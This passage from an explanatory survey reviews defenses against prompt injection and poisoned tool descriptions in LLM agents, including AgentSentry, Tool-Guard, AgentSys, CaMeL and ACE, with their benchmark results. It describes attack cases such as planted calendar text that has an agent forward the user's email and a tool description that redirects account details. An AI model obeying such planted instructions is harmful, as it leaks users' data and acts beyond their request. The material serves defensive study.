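2. **Inspect stored state.** The user goes through everything the agent has written to memory, skills and configuration since the server was connected. Searching for the description's exact wording isn't enough, because the agent may have rephrased it. Stored facts, such as a supplier's bank details, need comparing with the original records.
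3. **Restart.** The user opens a fresh session and checks the tool list before making a request.
4. **Restore only checked work.** The user supplies the original request again, along with any figures that match the source invoices. A handover summary written by the old session would be risky, because it could contain the planted instruction.

If the user restarted before removing the poisoned tool description, the new session would load it at its first call and might load a poisoned memory too. It could then save fresh copies of both. Inspecting the stored state matters because tests by Li and colleagues showed that instructions planted in memory can work in new sessions after failing in the original one.

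The main drawback of a reset is lost progress. With the context sizes from the earlier 30-step example, the model has read 566,500 of the job's 952,500 input tokens by the end of step 22, so starting over at that point would add about 59% to the total. Restoring checked figures avoids some of that extra input, but somebody has to spend time checking them.

A reset also can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent sent emails or made payments before step 22, rerunning the job might repeat them. If it had access to passwords or keys, the user may need to change them.

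### Removing suspect text during a task

The argument for this recovery is based on how hosts assemble the context, not on measured recovery rates. In a related experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller intervention, cutting suspect text out of a tool output. Their system, *AgentSentry*, pauses after each tool output, checks what the agent plans to do next, and identifies passages that seem to be directing it. It then repeats the decision without those passages and without carrying out any actions. If the planned action disappears while the user's request stays the same, the system treats the action as dependent on the planted text, removes the passages, and lets the agent continue.

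This effectively tests influence within a single run. In one example, the user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's unread email. The planted text was in the context while the agent looked up a contact and created the event, but removing the text would have changed neither action. The agent then proposed reading the inbox, which it did not propose when the text was removed. AgentSentry blocked the action, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

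The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models. On the 560 office attacks, they also tried weaker versions of the system with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max:

| Version | Attack succeeded | User's task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0% | 92.3% |
| Removal switched off | 22.5% | 58.2% |
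| Task stopped when an attack is detected | 0% | 55.4% |

Removing the text was no safer than stopping the task, but it saved 207 tasks that stopping would have lost. AgentSentry detects attacks by comparing the agent's choices with and without the suspect passages, so switching off removal also disabled detection, and the 22.5% doesn't measure the value of removal alone.

The system did less well in longer tests with delayed triggers, poisoned memory and instructions spread over several sources, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Its protection weakened as the planted text had to last longer. The system also struggled with corrupted facts. Two of 19 working attacks designed to get around it succeeded, both by presenting a false recipient as ordinary data.

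On clean tasks, AgentSentry took 2.2 times as long as an undefended agent and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues exclude poisoned tool descriptions from their tests and acknowledge that attacker text can remain elsewhere in the agent's state. Cleaning one output therefore does not replace the full recovery.

### Keeping tool descriptions apart

Shadowing works because the model reads one tool's description while deciding how to use another. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tool-Guard, a system meant to prevent this.

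Suppose the user asks for a bank transfer, and the description of a backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to a stranger. Tool-Guard handles this as follows:

1. The agent reads all the descriptions and proposes a call to the email tool.
2. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient come from the user or from earlier results.
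3. The call fails, so Tool-Guard doesn't run it and moves the email tool to a separate list.
4. The agent plans again, once with each list. When it considers the email tool, it should no longer see the backup tool's description. When it considers the remaining tools, it has no email tool to misuse.

Tool-Guard isolates the tool that the attacker wants to use, which may be legitimate, and keeps it available in case the user needs it later. This doesn't require identifying which description is poisoned.

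To test the system, the researchers poisoned about 40% of the tools in AgentDojo, choosing ones that agents seldom use. They also tested versions with parts of Tool-Guard missing. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Version | Attack success rate | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 43.3% | 76.3% |
| Checks only | 2.1% | 55.7% |
| Checks, with suspect tools hidden | 3.1% | 62.9% |
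| Checks and separate planning (Tool-Guard) | 2.1% | 72.2% |

On 97 tasks, the full system reduced successful attacks from 42 to 2, but completed tasks also fell from 74 to 70. The loss of four tasks could be chance, since the share of normal tasks that undefended GPT-4o completed varied from 73.2% to 80.4% between runs. With the four other models in the AgentDojo test, at most 1% of attacks succeeded against Tool-Guard.

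The checks provided almost all the protection. Separate planning kept the agent useful, because an agent whose call is rejected needs another way to proceed.

It is also unclear how separate the planning was. Shi and colleagues describe two isolated queries to the model, one for each list. But the prompt template in their appendix contains both lists, with an instruction to choose from only one. If the tests used that template, the poisoned description was still in the context when the model considered the email tool.

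Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. Its remaining failures were mostly in tasks that resembled the attack. For example, the checking model performed poorly when the user wanted an article summarized and sent to a colleague, while the attacker wanted messages posted to another channel. An automated method that repeatedly rewrote the poisoned description raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o-mini only to 2.1%.

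Defenses designed for poisoned outputs did much worse against these descriptions. Repeating the user's request after every tool call didn't help, as attacks succeeded 39.2% of the time without the reminder and 43.3% with it. DRIFT, which makes a plan in advance and checks for departures from it, didn't help either. Attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time without DRIFT and 24.7% with it, although this test was harder because the researchers had adapted some of the poisoned text to DRIFT.

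Shi and colleagues argue that a poisoned description continuously influences the model because the model receives it at every step. But they didn't report success by step, so their results can't show whether that influence lasts.

### Sub-agents with their own contexts

A host can also pass each tool output to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context, and show the main agent only the sub-agent's answer. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this to keep poisoned outputs out of the main agent's history.

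Before calling a tool, the main agent must specify the data it needs, such as a list of names and email addresses. A short-lived worker reads the raw output, fills in those fields and is then discarded. The worker never receives the user's request or the main agent's history. If the worker tries to call another tool that could change something, a checking model compares the call with the user's request. If the checker rejects the call, the system removes any text in the output that looks like instructions and lets the worker try again.

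In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, separate contexts provided most of the protection:

| Version | Attack success rate | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Checks and cleaning, without separate contexts | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Separate contexts only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

The full system used 3.25 million tokens for the benchmark, compared with 0.82 million without a defense. No attacks succeeded in tasks with four or more tool calls.

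Wen and colleagues attribute this to the shorter time that planted text stays in context. In undefended tasks with four calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the planted text came with the first output, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. They conclude that early text does more harm because the model keeps rereading it. But an agent that first sees the text in the last output also has little left to do, so later attacks could fail because the agent has fewer chances to carry them out.

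Attacker text can still reach the main agent inside a permitted field, because a name or a message can contain any text. Attacks that tried to exploit this succeeded up to 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks.

AgentSys offers no comparable protection against poisoned descriptions, because its main agent still reads every tool description. Dividing the tools among sub-agents should help in principle. If the agent that sends email never sees the calculator's description, the calculator's provider can't use that description to change the recipient. But a planner still has to assign work to the sub-agents, and it usually reads the descriptions too.

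In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each app its own model and context. They installed two apps that calculate taxi fares and planted an instruction in the description of one of them. The central planner read the instruction and left the other app out of the plan, so the user saw only one fare.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

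CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, goes further by settling the plan before any tool returns output. It builds on an idea from Willison and uses two models. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that says which tools to call and in what order. A second model reads untrusted text, for example to summarize it, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block calls that break a security policy.

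Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The program reads the notes, has the second model summarize them and sends the result. An instruction in the notes to email somebody else can't add a call to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. The instruction could still distort the summary, so CaMeL also needs policies on where data may go.

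CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description reaches the planning model before the model writes the program. CaMeL also relies on descriptions more than an ordinary agent does. Its planning model can't look at a tool's output and adapt, so developers have to describe each tool's output format in advance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In the paper's example, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent put them into a message to a third agent, which was supposed to send a summary to a colleague. The message included an instruction planted in the database. The third agent treated the message as its user's request, based its plan on it, and also emailed the details to an outside address. Each agent used CaMeL correctly,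 but text that one agent treated as untrusted reached another as an instruction.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defense, so these attacks were probably too weak to test the newest models properly.

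The added security made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drop from CaMeL was smaller, at 13.4 points, on the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

ACE, the system that Li, Mallick and colleagues propose, is the only one of these designs to plan without reading any installed tool's description. Its planner sees only the user's request and makes up the tools the task would need, such as a document loader and a text summarizer for a request to summarize a file. A separate model then looks for installed apps that could fill each role, evaluating each app independently so that one app's description can't exclude another. The software rejects any resulting plan that would send private data to an app without clearance for it.

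In the researchers' tests, ACE stopped the attack that had worked on IsolateGPT, as well as every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of injection tests. A malicious app can still describe itself as suitable for a role, but its description can't add steps to the plan. ACE handles only one request at a time, and its designers left sessions with several requests for future work.

### When the plan has to change

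The main objection to fixing the plan in advance is that useful agents often have to change it because of something a tool returns. A checkout page may tell the user to log in first. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks for a code it has sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores every instruction in tool outputs will fail at such tasks.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan. Their tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5. Even without an attack, the defenses prevented agents from finishing many or all of them:

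| Model | No defense | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 33.3% | 0% |

CaMeL's zero applies to tasks chosen because they can't be fully planned in advance, so it doesn't measure how much everyday work CaMeL would block. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out a natural way to handle an unexpected instruction. Both sides have a stake in the results, since members of the AgentDyn team also worked on DRIFT, AgentSys and Tool-Guard, and one of CaMeL's creators co-wrote *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

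Designers of plan-first systems have responded by making the plans more flexible. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Its planner tries to prepare for what might appear on the screen, so its programs average about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks a program before it runs, for instance to make sure that a high-impact action comes only after confirmation. If the program fails the check, the planning model repairs it and the system checks it again. The smaller losses on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that stronger models also write better plans.

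Preparing branches works only for events the planner can foresee. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose call fails because a service has changed. A useful agent would read the new documentation and switch to the new address, but one with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call indefinitely. The paper argues that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans and security policies during a task, and that the hard part is doing so safely. For example, a rule that payments may go only to recipients named in the user's request can block a legitimate payment, but a looser rule may let planted text raise the amount.

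More branches also give planted text more ways to influence what the agent does. Under CaMeL, untrusted text can't add an action to the program, but it can affect which prepared branch the agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach, since the planner wrote every branch. The harm depends on what the branches allow, and a planner that prepares for many situations may include actions the user wouldn't want in this one.

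AgentSys and Tool-Guard let the agent choose each call as it goes rather than follow a fixed plan. They rely on a model to judge whether a new call fits the user's request, and that model can approve a call that doesn't fit or reject one that does.
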